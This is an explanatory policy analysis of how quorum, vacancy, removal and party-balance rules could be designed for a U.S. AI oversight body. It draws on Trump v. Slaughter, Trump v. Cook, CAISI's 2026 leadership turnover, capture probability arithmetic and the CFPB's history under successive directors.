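# Quorum, Vacancy and Partisan Balance Rules for AI Oversight Bodies

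## What leadership rules are and why they matter for AI oversight

Leadership rules are the parts of a statute that set who runs a government agency, how those people get and lose their jobs, and how many of them must take part before the agency can lawfully act. They take up a page or two of a regulatory law and get little notice until a seat becomes vacant.

Suppose Congress has created a five-member commission that must approve AI developers' most capable models before release. The law requires a quorum of three members to issue a decision. One member's term has ended, the President has dismissed a second, and a third has left for a job in industry. A developer then applies to release a new model. The staff test it, find that it gives real help to someone trying to break into a power grid's computers, and recommend approval on condition that the developer fixes the problem first. Both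 remaining commissioners agree, but they cannot issue the order because they lack a quorum.

What happens to the model now depends on the default outcome, which is what the law allows or forbids when the commission makes no decision. If release requires the commission's approval, the developer and every other applicant, including those with harmless models, must wait until the President and the Senate seat a third commissioner. If the law lets a developer go ahead unless the commission objects within, say, 90 days, the model can go on sale on day 91 with the flaw still in it. A President who wanted the second result could get it by leaving the seats empty.

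### The rules a statute sets

One leadership rule sets how many people run an agency. A single-head agency has one director, administrator or secretary, who decides alone. A commission has several members who decide by vote, and drafters usually pick an odd number so that a full commission cannot tie. A deadlock is a vote that produces no decision because it is tied or falls short of the required majority. With an odd number of seats and simple majority voting, ties come mostly from vacancies and from members who sit out a case.

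Leadership rules also determine who chooses the leaders. A principal officer is a top official whom the President must nominate and the Senate must confirm. An inferior officer works under a principal officer, and Congress may let a department head make the appointment alone. A department head can fill a job quickly, whereas a nominee for a commission may wait months for a Senate vote, and senators who dislike the agency can decline to hold one.

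Members of commissions normally serve fixed terms, staggered to end in different years so that the whole body doesn't turn over at once. Longer terms slow the rate at which a President can replace members. On a five-seat commission with five-year terms, one term ends each year, so a President can fill four of the five seats in four years without dismissing anyone. With seven-year terms, about three terms end in the same period.

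A fixed term protects a member only if the President cannot dismiss them early. Under at-will removal, the President may dismiss an official for any reason or none. For-cause protection limits dismissal to faults listed in the statute, usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Congress wrote this protection into the laws of dozens of commissions. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, Congress probably can no longer do so for commissioners who exercise executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress can still stagger terms, but this no longer guarantees that members will serve them in full.

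A party-balance rule caps the number of members who may belong to one political party, commonly at three of five. It does not require anyone to appoint members of the other party, so a President can comply by filling three seats with party allies and leaving two empty.

A quorum is the number of members who must take part for a body to act lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service, some commissions, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, have a quorum set in their statute, but many do not. Quorum rules are easy to confuse with voting rules, which set how many of the participating members must agree. A supermajority rule is a voting rule that requires more votes than a simple majority, such as four out of five.

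The last set of rules covers vacancies, which are leadership seats with no confirmed holder. A holdover clause lets a member stay on after the term ends until a successor arrives or a set date passes. An acting official temporarily does the job of a vacant office without Senate confirmation to that office. Acting officials can fill in for directors and secretaries, but the general federal law on acting service excludes the members of most commissions. Delegation is a body's transfer of some of its powers to staff or to a smaller group of members, and a body can prepare for losing its quorum by delegating while it still has one. In the case of the imaginary commission, a holdover clause would have kept the first member in place and the quorum intact, and a delegation might have let the staff impose the condition themselves.

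### Capture and loss of continuity

Leadership rules guard against two failures, and a drafter can test any proposed rule by its effect on each.

A regulator is captured when it serves the interests of the firms it regulates, or of one political patron, instead of its legal purpose. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy examined the risk of industry capture in plans to copy FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. They compared AI companies paying for their own evaluators to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent capture by requiring more public governors than industry ones on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the public governors'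 own conflicts of interest can shift over time and pull the board with them, even while it meets its seat quota. Their argument rests on analogy with finance, since no AI body of this kind has operated yet, but it is more pressing for AI because the people who know how to test frontier models increasingly work for the companies that build them.

A political patron can capture a regulator too. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, describes how officials at the Commerce Department's small AI testing center were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften or bury the center's results to please technology companies, in which case the same channel would serve both political and industry capture. Others thought that closeness to the President might bring the center prominence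 and money. The account comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the report gives no instance of a changed finding. A drafter still has to take the risk seriously, because informal reporting lines leave few traces.

The other failure is loss of continuity, when nobody can lawfully act. This can happen without bad faith, because terms run out, people resign, and the Senate is too busy to confirm replacements. It can also be deliberate. Where the default outcome favors the regulated firms, leaving seats empty becomes an easy route to capture, since an empty commission cannot refuse anything.

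A rule that reduces one failure can worsen the other. Take the five-member commission again, with a cap of three members from one party and a quorum of three. Three members of the President's party can meet and decide everything without the other two. Raising the quorum to four would require at least one member from outside the largest party to attend, which makes capture by a patron harder. But two empty seats, rather than three, would then be enough to stop the commission from acting. A President who may dismiss members at will can empty two seats, and a hostile Senate can keep them empty. The Congressional Research Service notes that quorum and supermajority rules may limit one party's control of an agency, but may also make it harder for the agency to act quickly or at all.

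Rules that favor continuity weaken the Senate's check on who leads an agency. If the law lets the President put an acting official in an empty post for a year, the agency keeps working, but for that year it is run by someone the Senate has not examined.

### The position in December 2026

No federal AI regulator has binding power to approve or block a model. The nearest equivalent is the testing center that the Associated Press described, in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. A House bill would rename it again and restore the initials CAISI, which are the simplest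 to keep using.

CAISI tests AI systems under voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its listed tasks include no power of approval. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

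The center has had repeated leadership vacancies in 2026. One director lasted only days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). The Commerce Department expected at the time to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in early November. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

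The center has kept working through this turnover. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its safety assessments, but on 24 November NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), asked for public comment on a new draft from the center. An office that tests by agreement needs no quorum, and an acting director can keep it open. The same turnover would be much more serious at an agency whose approval a developer needed before release.

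Developers' dealings with the government also remain voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The law firm Cooley notes in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) that this part of the order expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

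Congress is considering several proposals for AI oversight. In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce to make rules for AI developers and license private assessors, according to Rep. Trahan's office in *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). In July, the White House was also reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA, but none of these proposals is law.

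### Three agencies that serve as precedents

With no AI regulator to study, the evidence has to come from older agencies, and three of them matter most.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Congress created it in 2010 with one director, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms for a five-year term. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that the President could remove the director only for cause. Acting directors have run the bureau for long stretches.

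The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales and decides whether companies may build interstate gas pipelines. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and by statute, three are needed for a quorum. Because companies need FERC's approval before starting certain projects, it is the closest existing model for an AI licensing body. In 2017 it went about six months without a quorum, as long as six of the 30-day windows in the current AI framework.

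The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law across most of the economy. It also has five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, but their terms last seven years. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter, whose case is *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the commission continued with only Republican members.

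### The order of the decisions

Some of a drafter's choices rule out others, so making them in the following order avoids most backtracking.

1. Decide what the body will do to private companies. Writing binding rules, judging cases and suing in federal court all count as executive power, and a body with such powers will probably have leaders whom the President can dismiss at will.
2. Choose one head or several. A single head makes party balance and quorum irrelevant.
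3. For a commission, set the party cap, and decide what follows if a President leaves the other party's seats empty.
4. Set the quorum and the voting rule together, after counting how many seats are likely to be filled in a bad year and not just in a good one.
5. Write the rules for empty seats: holdovers, acting officials, and who may appoint them.
6. Fix the default outcome for an application that nobody can decide, and choose which powers the staff may use in the meantime.
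7. Consider which tasks, such as testing or standard-setting, could go to a body outside the President's control, and who would pay for it.

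## What the Constitution still lets Congress decide

Whether Congress can protect an AI body's leaders from dismissal now depends largely on what the body can do to private companies. The Constitution provides for impeachment but has no clause on ordinary dismissals. The rule comes from a century of lawsuits, some brought by officials a President had fired and others by companies and investors that objected to an agency's conduct. The Supreme Court reviewed most of these cases in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), and drafters need these cases to see which older designs no longer work.

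### From Myers to the emergency orders of 2025

President Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Myers sued for his lost pay, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the President has to execute the laws and cannot do it alone, so he must be able to dismiss the people who do it for him.

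The Court changed course nine years later. President Roosevelt had dismissed FTC commissioner William Humphrey about five years before Humphrey's term ended, without citing the cause that the FTC's statute required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously for the estate because, in their view, the FTC used no executive power. They reasoned that it helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and helped the courts by recommending antitrust remedies. Congress then copied the design for later commissions.

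The Court weakened the reasoning behind *Humphrey's Executor* long before it abandoned the result. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), a case about a special prosecutor, it conceded that even the powers the FTC held in 1935 would now count as executive "at least to some degree". In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), it rejected a double layer of protection for the board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss the board's members, and only for cause, and the justices assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause too. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor* to the CFPB because the bureau had a single director. Three justices in that majority suggested that Congress could fix the problem by turning the bureau into a commission, but that would no longer work.

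*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The justices rejected the argument that an agency with a single head and narrower powers deserved different treatment. They also held that an invalid removal clause does not by itself undo an agency's actions, and that a challenger must show that the clause caused harm. An AI developer therefore probably could not overturn a license denial just by showing that the licensing law contains an invalid removal clause.

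President Trump raised the remaining question in 2025 by dismissing dozens of commissioners. Lower courts reinstated Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals. In May 2025 the Supreme Court put both reinstatements on hold. The majority thought the government would likely show that the two boards exercise considerable executive power. It also thought that letting a dismissed officer keep using that power would do more harm than making a wrongly dismissed officer wait. Wilcox and Harris had warned that this reasoning would also apply to the Federal Reserve. The majority disagreed, calling the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in a passage reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

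In July the Court let the President keep three dismissed members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission out of office while their case continued, and in September it did the same with Slaughter at the FTC. None of these orders finally decided a case, but they ended the protection from removal in practice about a year before the Court ended it in law. By December 2025 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had ruled that the protections of both the labor board and the merit board were invalid (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*, 2025).

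### The decision in Slaughter

By March 2025 the FTC had two members from each party because its Democratic chair had resigned, as chairs customarily do after a change of administration. When the President dismissed Slaughter and the other Democrat, he told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He alleged no cause, so the case depended entirely on whether Congress could require cause for removal.

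Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, said Congress could not protect these officers from dismissal by the President. Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President and charges him with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. The framers had considered a plural executive and rejected it, partly because people who share power can blame one another when things go wrong. The President needs officers to help him, but on Roberts's account they use his power and have none of their own. If he could not dismiss them, they could use it against his wishes while voters held him responsible.

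Roberts found confirmation of the President's removal power in the debates of 1789, when the First Congress set up the executive departments. The House struck out a clause giving the President power to dismiss the Secretary of Foreign Affairs, because granting that power would have implied that it belonged to Congress.

The definition of executive power matters most to a drafter. Roberts listed three FTC powers. The FTC writes rules with the force of law, such as those defining unfair or deceptive business practices. It investigates companies and judges cases against them in-house, and its orders can carry penalties before any court reviews them. It also sues in federal court on behalf of the United States; a recent suit against Amazon ended in a $2.5 billion judgment. More generally, an agency that carries out a command of Congress against private parties is exercising executive power, "no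 ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The justices did not need to decide whether one of these powers alone would be enough, but because Roberts called each one executive, a drafter should assume that it would.

Slaughter pointed to boards from the 1790s that seemed to work at some distance from the President. The Sinking Fund Commission, which managed the national debt, had five members, and the President could not dismiss two of them, the Vice President and the Chief Justice, from their main jobs. Roberts answered that the President could still have removed them from the commission. The statute for another body, a board that settled war debts with the states, did not purport to limit removal. The dissent replied that no President is known to have removed anyone from the Sinking Fund Commission, and that a fixed term, such as members of the war-debt board had, was widely understood at the time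 to rule out early dismissal. The record is too thin to settle much, but Roberts put the burden on those defending removal protection, and they could not show a clear early example.

The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except the observation that a body with no executive power need not fall under the rule. It also said that it usually strikes only the invalid protection and leaves the rest of the statute in force. A for-cause removal clause in an AI law would therefore probably leave the President in full control of an agency that Congress meant to be independent. Drafters who would rather have no agency than one the President controls should provide that the agency's powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection.

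### The concurrence and the dissent

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that it gives the President control of commissions that still have wide power to make rules and judge cases in-house. Congress may have given them that power only because it believed that the President would not control them. The President can now use all of them together. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a hostile rule from a second and an in-house case at a third.

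Congress can delegate power by simple majority, but a President will probably veto a bill that takes it back, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. This is a reason to include a sunset date in a new AI law, because powers that expire on their own don't need a veto-proof majority to end. Gorsuch also wants courts to review vague grants of power more strictly. A law that told an AI regulator only to prevent "unreasonable risk" would invite such a challenge.

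Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, disputed the majority's account of the history. She argued that the question in 1789 was whether the President needed the Senate's consent to dismiss an officer. No version of the bill addressed whether Congress could limit his reasons. She cited scholars broadly sympathetic to the majority who read the debate the same way. Congress began protecting commissioners from at-will dismissal in 1887, and more than a dozen Presidents accepted the practice. Roberts replied that repetition does not make a practice lawful. Congress had written the legislative veto, which let it cancel executive decisions without passing a law, into nearly 300 provisions before the Court struck it down.

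The dissent has the stronger argument about the events of 1789, but that doesn't help a drafter because six justices voted the other way. The dissent's complaint that the majority left the limits of its rule undefined is more useful, because it shows where the next lawsuits will come.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the for-cause protection of the Federal Reserve's governors by five votes to four. The President had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before her appointment. She was the first governor any President had tried to fire in the bank's 111 years. Roberts held that she was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that courts can keep a governor in office while the dispute continues. The Court did not decide whether the President has good cause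 to remove her.

The government had not challenged the protection itself, but Justice Thomas did in his dissent. Roberts replied that the Fed continues the arrangement of the first two national banks. The First Congress chartered the first in 1791, and its directors answered only to private stockholders. The second, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, five of whom the President could appoint and remove. Both banks influenced the money supply, and the founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would ruin public credit.

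An AI regulator could copy the Fed's long terms and private funding, but not its historical roots. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests, from the two decisions together, that the Court might look for founding-era precedents when it judges other removal protections. No early Congress set up an independent body to approve new technology before sale. Congress could not get around this by giving AI regulation to the Fed, because Roberts wrote in a footnote that the decision does not endorse new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

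Supporters of an independent AI regulator could argue that public trust in safety decisions also depends on keeping politics out, and the three *Slaughter* dissenters would probably be receptive. Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy. But only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined both majorities, and both tied the exception to the central bank. Justice Barrett, who thought the Court should not have reached the question, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. That tension could lead a later Court to narrow the exception as easily as to widen it.

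### Who may appoint whom

*Slaughter* concerned principal officers. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, inferior officers also need Senate confirmation unless Congress lets the President alone, a court, or a department head appoint them. Congress cannot make these appointments itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court ruled that Federal Election Commission members picked by congressional leaders could not enforce election law, though they could gather information.

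Under *Edmond v. United States* (1997), an inferior officer is one whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges who were appointed by the Secretary of Commerce and whose rulings no superior in the executive branch could review. The Court found that power too great for inferior officers and cured the defect by letting the head of the patent office review their decisions. In an AI agency, a chief examiner appointed by a department head could decide license applications, as long as a Senate-confirmed official could overrule the decisions.

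Congress can also let a commission appoint inferior officers. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the justices treated the SEC as a department and its commissioners jointly as its head. The Appointments Clause does not cover ordinary employees, who hold no significant federal authority, and agencies hire them under civil service rules.

### Questions the Court left open

Before *Slaughter*, Congress could protect some inferior officers from dismissal, but it is unclear whether it still can. The Court had allowed limits on the dismissal of a naval officer in 1886 and of the special prosecutor in *Morrison*. The Congressional Research Service thinks the new decision puts both such limits and the department head's control over dismissal in question, since a President might now claim the right to dismiss inferior officers directly. At oral argument, the government did not deny that its reasoning would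 also apply to inferior officers. This matters for AI oversight because testers and examiners are the people a captured agency would most want to replace.

Roberts said Congress may still create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and noted that it has chartered entities such as Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts without making them arms of the President. He drew on *Buckley*, where the Court contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform. But he also counted the FTC's investigations as executive work because the agency uses them to enforce the law. To avoid exercising executive power, an AI oversight body is on safer ground gathering information with a company's consent than demanding it under threat of a fine.

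Congress has created some federal courts, such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. Lawyers call these non-Article III courts, and the justices did not decide whether their judges' protections against removal are valid. A drafter might want such a court to hear appeals from refused AI licenses. That would be risky, because the Court has treated in-house adjudication by agencies as executive, and the D.C. Circuit had already refused to uphold the merit board's protections, even though that board mostly judges disputes. Sending appeals to the ordinary federal courts avoids the problem.

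Lower courts will rule on these questions first, so a drafter should check for new decisions before relying on any of these options, especially decisions from the D.C. Circuit, which handled the Wilcox, Slaughter and Cook appeals.

### What Congress may still use

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools Congress still has. The most reliable is control over agencies' powers. Congress can decline to grant a power, divide it among agencies, move it or take it back. The first two work best at the start, before a President has a power to defend with a veto.

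The Senate's power to confirm appointees also remains, and Congress can extend it to inferior officers. For example, Congress could require confirmation for the head of model testing as well as for the commissioners. That would give senators some influence over whom the President picks, but it could also leave another post vacant.

Congress can require an AI oversight body to give public notice, keep a written record, explain its decisions and meet deadlines. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural laws like these. A President can still dismiss a commissioner over a vote, but these requirements make it harder for the replacement to reverse the decision quietly.

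Congress can also require a quorum or a supermajority vote, which gives the Senate, or any minority members still in office, some power over a commission. *Slaughter* did not consider such rules. Their best defense is that they force no one on the President. Roberts objected to burdening him with people he cannot work with, and a quorum rule only requires him to find enough people whom the Senate will accept.

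### Three AI bodies under the rule

A rough test for each power in the draft is what happens to a company that ignores the body. If the body can penalize the company, block it or take it to court, the body is using executive power, and the President can dismiss its leaders at will. If nothing happens to the company, their protection from dismissal may survive.

Congress could probably protect the director of a measurement institute from removal if the institute only tested models that developers volunteered, published the scores and reported to Congress, and if developers that declined faced nothing worse than bad publicity. The case would be stronger if the institute stood outside any executive department. CAISI would be a weaker candidate because it sits within the Commerce Department, even though it works by agreement. The protection would also become doubtful if Congress let the institute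 seize models, or if another law banned the release of any model that failed its tests. Such a ban would make the published score, in effect, a license decision.

A licensing commission fails the test because a developer cannot sell a model without its approval. Congress should assume that the President can dismiss every commissioner at any time, and should put the safeguards into the license process. The statute can specify the tests a model must pass, require the commission to publish the results with its reasons, and allow appeals to federal court. Congress could also try giving removal protection to the examiners who run the tests and make no policy. That protection might not survive in court, but its chances are better than they look. The Supreme Court rejected two layers of protection in *Free Enterprise Fund*, and with commissioners now removable at will, examiners would have only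 one. If the courts struck it down, the rest of the license process would remain in force.

Only officials whom the President can dismiss may lead a body that can order a developer to halt a training run and sue if the developer refuses. Congress could still have the measurement institute judge whether a run is dangerous and publish any finding that it is. The official in charge would then have to halt the run or explain in writing, within days, why not. A President who wanted the run to continue could allow it, but the public would know about the finding.

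Congress could go further and ban training past a danger threshold set in the statute, so that the ban applied without anyone's order. Enforcement would still depend on the President, because the Court treats the decision whether to sue as part of executive power. In either version, the statute should state the halt power explicitly. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress, and general language about AI safety might not be clear enough to let it stop a training run.

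## Choosing between one head and several

The President can now probably dismiss the leaders of an AI regulator with binding powers whether it has one head or several, so a commission has lost its main advantage. The choice depends mainly on how quickly the agency must act and how hard it would be to take control of it.

### The case for one head

A director who accepts the staff's recommendation can sign an order the same afternoon, while commissioners have to circulate drafts and bargain over wording. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 also requires most commissions to announce a meeting a week ahead, although a majority can vote for shorter notice, and many commissions vote in writing without meeting. Delay can do more harm in AI than in most industries, because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, nobody can recall the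 copies.

Having a single head also makes it clear whom to blame, which was one of the framers' reasons for wanting a single President. If a director approves a model that later helps someone attack a hospital, senators know to summon the director.

A single-head agency is easier to staff because it needs only one nominee and one confirmation vote. Government salaries would make it hard to find five commissioners who understand frontier models and can give up their financial ties to the developers, and the President would have to find another each year. If a director leaves, an acting director can step in at once, whereas most commissions have to wait for the Senate to confirm a replacement.

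### The case for several

Five people can bring different knowledge to a decision. A statute could ask for one member with a background in computer security and another with a background in biology, and a single director is unlikely to have both. Members who must persuade each other also have to give reasons.

A commissioner who loses the vote can also publish a dissent. *Insulating Agencies* (2010), by the New York University law professor Rachel Barkow, compares such dissents to a fire alarm because they alert Congress and the public to decisions that deserve a closer look. A dissenter has seen the file and usually has staff to help explain what is wrong with the decision. A deputy who publicly disagrees with a single director lacks that standing and can expect to lose the job.

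Staggered terms slow policy changes, which helps developers who plan training runs years ahead. Anyone who wants to control the agency also has to win over three people instead of one.

Some of these advantages are weaker now that a President can dismiss members early, starting with dissenters. Even on a full commission, the chair, whom the President usually designates, tends to control the agenda and the staff. The Sunshine Act also discourages the frank discussion that is supposed to justify having several members. On a five-member commission with a quorum of three, two members can discuss a pending case privately, but if a third joins them, the conversation may count as a meeting under the Act.

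### What researchers have found

Scholars have studied the structure of agencies much more closely than its effects. In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (2013), Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz surveyed federal agencies for seven features associated with independence, including removal protection, multiple members and party balance. They found no feature that all the so-called independent agencies shared, and concluded that agencies lie along a continuum. In *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015), Jennifer Selin coded 50 structural features of 321 agencies and used a statistical model to place each agency on two scales, one for legal limits on who may lead it and one for limits on political review of its policies. An agency can rank high on one scale and low on the other, so calling a body a commission does not settle how independent it is. Both studies measured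 what the statutes provide and did not test whether commissions resist pressure better than directors do.

Barkow's article on capture used legal analysis and case studies to argue that lawyers had worried too much about the President's removal power. Even when an agency's leaders are secure in their jobs, an industry can capture it through its budget, the prospect of later employment, or its dependence on the industry for information. Barkow recommended secure funding, limits on the jobs officials may take afterwards, and in-house research. These measures work as well under one head as under five, and *Slaughter* does not forbid any of them.

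In *Why Who Does What Matters* (2014), David Hyman and William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, argued that an agency performs better when a new task fits its existing skills and reputation, and that Congress often assigns tasks for political reasons instead. This suggests that the choice of host department for an AI office may matter more than how many people lead it. The office has to compete for its department's attention, and a secretary with larger concerns may give it little.

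In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), Alan Blinder and John Morgan had Princeton students set interest rates in a simulated economy, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of five. The groups made better decisions on average and were no slower. But the experiment measured delay by how much data the students waited for before deciding, not by elapsed time. The students also faced no lobbying or threats of dismissal.

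None of this shows which design an industry captures less often. Congress does not assign designs at random, and it rarely converts an existing agency from one to the other, so there are few clean comparisons. Capture is also hard to recognize, because a lenient decision may be corrupt or simply correct. Writing on AI agencies has barely addressed the question. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) compared three places to put an AI authority and four ways to staff it, but did not consider how many people should lead it. Its warnings about staff apply to either design, though. Fellows on loan from industry bring current knowledge but may later take a competitor's secrets to their next employer. Permanent employees are less of a problem, but they may also want private-sector jobs.

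### How many people an outsider must win over

Simple arithmetic shows when several members are safer than one. Suppose a company or political patron has a 20% chance of capturing any given official, regardless of whether it captures the others. It then has a 20% chance of capturing a single head.

Controlling a commission of five takes at least three members. If each member independently has a 20% chance of being captured, the chance of capturing exactly three is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12%, because there are ten ways to pick the three. The chance of capturing exactly four is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.64%, and the chance of capturing all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. These add up to about 5.8%, less than a third of the 20% risk with one head.

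| Chance of capturing each official | One head | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the same mathematics for juries in 1785. If each member is more than 50% likely to decide wrongly, a commission does worse than a single head, because a larger group more reliably produces the result its members lean toward. An AI commission could reach that point if nearly every qualified nominee came from a few developers and expected to return to them. Adding seats would then make the problem worse, and Barkow's limits on later employment would be the better remedy.

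The middle column also applies to a five-seat commission with two seats empty. If the risk per official is 20%, those two vacancies nearly double the commission's risk, from 5.8% to 10.4%.

The larger weakness is assuming that each capture is independent. Suppose that in some share of cases, *r*, a common cause determines whether all five members are captured or none are. One such cause would be a President who appoints only loyalists and dismisses anyone who proves disloyal. The commission's overall risk is then 0.2 × *r* + 0.058 × (1 − *r*). If *r* is one half, the risk is 12.9%. If *r* is 1, it is 20%, and the commission is no safer than a single director.

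At-will removal pushes *r* toward 1 for capture by a President. A company that wants a favorable ruling still has to win over members one by one, unless it can persuade the White House to pressure them. A commission therefore keeps more of its advantage over a single head when the threat is capture by a company than when it is capture by a President.

Andrew Freedman thinks that *r* was never low. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, he argues that commissioners always faced real penalties for defying a President and rewards for falling in line. His nonprofit, Fathom, promotes private verification of AI systems as an alternative, and there is at least one good counterexample to his claim. In January 2018 FERC unanimously rejected a plan from President Trump's energy secretary to subsidize coal and nuclear plants, although Trump had appointed four of its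 five members. At the time, however, the law still protected those members from dismissal over policy.

The odds also depend on what the outsider wants. A company that only wants to prevent an enforcement action needs enough members to block a vote. On a five-member body, that is still three under simple majority voting, but only two if the law requires four votes to act. The chance of capturing at least two is 26%, which is higher than the risk with a single head.

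These figures all rest on an invented 20% and assume that every member has equal power. Where the chair controls the staff and decides what comes to a vote, capturing the chair may be worth more than capturing two ordinary members.

### The CFPB under successive leaders

The CFPB is the best real case because Congress considered both designs for it and has argued about the choice ever since. Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed a consumer finance commission in 2007, and President Obama's 2009 plan had a five-member board. The bill the House passed that December would have started the agency under a director and later switched it to a commission. But the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the Senate's version, which put the bureau inside the Federal Reserve under one director.

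Opponents used the empty director's post to reopen the question. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would not confirm anyone until Congress replaced the director with a commission and made other changes. The bureau opened in July without a director, and until it had one it could not use its new powers over payday lenders and other nonbank companies, which covered much of the work Congress had created it to do.

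The House passed bills in 2011 and 2014 to replace the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director with a commission. In 2016 the Republican Financial CHOICE Act again proposed a five-member commission. After Donald Trump won the presidency, the sponsors revised the bill to keep a single director, whom the President could dismiss at will, and the House passed that version in 2017. Once President Biden took office, Republicans went back to introducing commission bills. Legislators seem to like a single head when their own party will choose it. A drafter should therefore discount both parties' arguments about structure.

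Policy at the bureau swung with its leaders. Richard Cordray, the first director, ran it from January 2012 to November 2017 and reported about $12 billion in relief for consumers. Mick Mulvaney, who had backed abolishing the bureau while in Congress, succeeded him as acting director. Mulvaney dropped a lawsuit against four online payday lenders and for one quarter requested no money from the Federal Reserve, running the bureau on its reserves. Christopher Peterson of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, found in *Dormant* (2019) that public enforcement cases fell about 80% between 2015 and 2018, to 11.

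Kathy Kraninger, whom the same President appointed, revoked the central part of Cordray's payday lending rule, which had required lenders to check that borrowers could repay. But enforcement cases climbed back to nearly 50 in 2020, so the choice of director evidently mattered as well as the choice of President. Rohit Chopra, President Biden's director, then turned to bank and credit card fees and capped most late fees at $8. A court blocked the cap before it took effect. After Trump dismissed Chopra in February 2025, the bureau joined the banks in asking the court to strike down the cap.

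The next swing was the largest. Trump put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge of the bureau as acting director, and Vought told staff to stop nearly all work. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, the bureau closed 83% of its open examinations of companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has started one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. The bureau said the changes would reduce the burden on companies and keep it within its legal powers. Its officials did not answer GAO's questions about trends in supervision, and they had declined to meet GAO at all for a January report. A commission with even one opposing member might have given Congress another source of information.

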